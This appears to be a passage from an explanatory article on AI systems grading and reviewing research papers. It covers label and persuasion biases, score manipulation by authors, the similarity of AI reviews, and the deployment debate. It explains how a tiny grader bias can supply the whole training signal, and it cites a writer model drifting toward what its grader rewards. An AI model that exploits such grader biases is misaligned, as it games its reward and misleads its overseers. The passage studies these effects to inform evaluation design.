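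These rises are small compared with how lenient the grading already was. Without persuasion, the two Qwen models and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions average grades of 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5. A good method with one arithmetic slip may deserve some credit, but the pattern still resembles the results for papers, where errors lowered scores only slightly and irrelevant wording had a measurable effect.

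The graders are old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest of them, GPT-4.1 mini, came out in April 2025. Leysen and colleagues cite other tests, from 2025 and 2026, in which a label changed a model's grade although the text stayed the same:

- Models preferred answers labelled as the work of an expert or another human to those labelled as a language model's. Their explanations did not mention the label.
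- Naming the model that had supposedly written a text raised scores if the name was Claude and lowered them if it was Gemini, whichever model had really written it.
- Telling a model that a research proposal was its own, or another model's, shifted its rating.

The sensitivity to outside cues that Wang and colleagues found with institutions also appears when models grade other kinds of text. The size of the shifts is less likely to carry over from papers, because a grader can check every line of a short mathematical solution, whereas a paper's reviewer has to connect passages many pages apart. Many mathematics and programming tasks also have answers that a program can verify, so the reward need not depend on a model's opinion. The results for papers are most relevant to grading long research reports, essays and advice, which have no answer key.

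Training can also make a small bias matter more. Some methods generate several answers to the same question and reinforce those with above-average rewards. They first convert each reward $r_i$ to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that question and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the grader gives 3.6 to the four that appeal to consistency and 3.5 to the others. The average is 3.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the persuasive answers get +1 and the rest get −1. A full-point gap would give exactly the same values. When nothing else separates the answers, even a tiny bias supplies the entire training signal.

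Real grades also vary by chance. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the persuasive answers would get only about +0.1 on average. But training repeats the comparison over many thousands of questions, so chance errors tend to cancel out while the bias keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

Nguyen and Bagci cite earlier research in which a model that repeatedly refined its output for a model grader drifted towards what the grader rewarded. The numbers did not drift this way in their own four rounds of revision, so the effect probably depends on the amount of optimisation and on whether the process changes the writer itself. To test how far the results on papers apply to training, an experimenter could train a writer on an AI reviewer's scores and regularly check the writer's numbers against the data. The reward would be failing if the scores kept rising while accuracy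 fell.

### Useful comments and unreliable scores

An AI reviewer's advice can be useful even when its score is bad, because readers can check each comment and discard the wrong ones. If the reviewer points out that the skin disease paper gives an accuracy of 84% in the text and 81% in a table, an area chair can look up both numbers in a minute. But if it gives the paper a 6, nobody can see how much the wrong number, the importance of the topic or the confident tone of the abstract affected the score.

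To give a good score, a reviewer also has to decide how much each strength and weakness matters, and this is where AI reviewers seem weakest. Biswas and colleagues classified the written feedback on AAAI's pilot, and the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. In their benchmark of edited papers, the AAAI system found 76% of the planted faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The stage that examined significance found 82 of those 154 faults, but only 69 appeared in the final reviews, so the system lost some correct criticisms when compiling the reviews.

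The AAAI-26 survey received 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the reader hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). Respondents rated them worse on the other three, for putting too much emphasis on minor issues, making more technical errors and giving slightly more unhelpful advice.

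Two features of the survey probably favoured the AI reviews. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and only human reviews contained scores, so authors angry about a low score could blame only a human reviewer. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, which would lower the average for human reviews if authors are harsher than committee members towards any review of their work. The differences between ratings of AI and human reviews were also consistently smaller among committee members than among authors.

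Kim, Yoon and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because scientists from the relevant fields checked each criticism. GPT-5.2 outperformed the best human reviewer of each paper, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

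The comparison gave the AI reviewers some advantages. The instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer who lists only the most important problems will usually do better per criticism than one who also mentions small ones. The journals had also published all 82 papers with their human reviews, and some of this material may have been in the models' training data.

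Comments may also be harder to manipulate than scores, since Kaneko's search raised scores without making the reviews correspondingly more positive. So even when an author raises the score, the area chair may still get a list of real problems.

### How similar AI reviews are

Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because different people notice different things. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers weaken this benefit, and call the problem a "hivemind effect". They converted each review into a numerical representation and measured the similarity between pairs of reviews, with 1 as the maximum. In a simulation with 60 ICLR 2026 papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews.

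AI reviews of different papers also resembled one another more than human reviews did. The average similarity was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude, and 0.470 for human reviewers. Some of the similarity between AI reviews came from stock phrases. Claude used the words "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

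The effect was much smaller in the real ICLR reviews, where fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. Real reviewers use different models and prompts, which probably makes their AI reviews more varied than those in the simulation.

Reviews with similar wording can make different criticisms, but the differences grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared individual criticisms and found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their points, while pairs of human reviewers overlapped on 3.1%. An area chair should therefore not treat the same complaint in three AI reviews as three independent opinions.

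On a separate measure, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same share as another human reviewer did (25.8%). Around a quarter of the AI reviewer's criticisms matched none made by the human reviewers. Adding one AI review to several human reviews would therefore broaden the criticism a paper receives, but replacing the human reviews with AI ones would narrow it.

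### Human reviewers have some of the same faults

In the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, two committees independently reviewed 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices. The human committees therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but their decisions were far from consistent. A similar experiment in 2014 had almost the same result.

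Human reviewers also miss planted flaws. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. An AI reviewer's failure to notice a flaw is therefore not enough reason to prefer a human reviewer. The experiment doesn't prove that AI reviewers are better at finding errors, because AI reviewers were tested on different papers and flaws.

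Presentation influences people as well. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave higher quality ratings to reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. In another study, which Leysen and colleagues cite, a statement that AI tools had helped write a news article slightly lowered its ratings from both human readers and two language models. None of these experiments gave people and AI reviewers the same edited papers, so they do not show which group reacts more strongly to wording.

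Even if individual human reviewers were just as biased, using one AI reviewer for a whole conference would create two additional problems. First, its preferences would affect every paper. Suppose one human reviewer in three takes off a point for cautious writing. A cautious paper with three randomly chosen reviewers would lose a third of a point on average, and about 30% of such papers would lose nothing. If the conference instead used one model with that preference, every cautious paper would lose the full point.

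The second problem is that authors who know or can guess which model the conference uses can test many versions of their abstract on it, which they cannot do with human reviewers.

### The argument over deployment

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not use today's AI systems to write reviews. They say any such system must preserve the variety of opinion that several experts provide, and authors must not be able to raise its scores easily without improving the science. In their view, current systems fail both conditions, and a system that met both would still leave questions about who is responsible when a review is wrong.

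Most AAAI-26 respondents who gave an opinion found the AI reviews useful, which seems to contradict this. But Biswas and colleagues describe AI and human reviews as complementary, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues reach the same conclusion about journal papers. Baumann and colleagues cite the AAAI survey in support of their position. All three groups oppose replacing human reviewers with current AI systems, but they disagree about whether a conference should add an AI review to the human ones.

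Their objections apply only partly to a system like AAAI's. The ease of gaming AI scores is a strong argument against using them, but the AAAI reviews contained no scores. AI reviews also resemble one another, which is a strong argument against a panel of AI reviewers, but AAAI added one AI review to at least two human ones. The other problems remain. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Someone also has to read the longer reviews and identify the false complaints.

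Reviewers are divided on AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews, while 61.5% of respondents to the AAAI survey expected AI reviews to be useful in future. The surveys asked different questions, and someone can expect a tool to be useful and still object to it on principle.

A conference can also separate comments from scores more easily in an official system than through a rule for individual reviewers. AAAI could leave scores out of its system, whereas 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under ICML's permissive policy reported at least one use that the policy banned. A reviewer who has already uploaded a paper for help understanding it can get a score by asking one more question.

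Leysen and colleagues would limit AI reviewers to checking a paper's claims, trying to reproduce its results and finding mistakes in its references, and would leave judgments about novelty and importance to people. They also recommend that conferences test an AI reviewer on the decisions it will affect. AAAI could not measure how the AI reviews in its pilot affected decisions, because every paper that entered full review received one, which left no comparison group. A later conference could produce an AI review for every paper but show it to area chairs for only a random half. Comparing acceptance rates between the two halves, especially among borderline papers, would show how much the reviews influence decisions. Independent experts could then judge whether the changed decisions were better.
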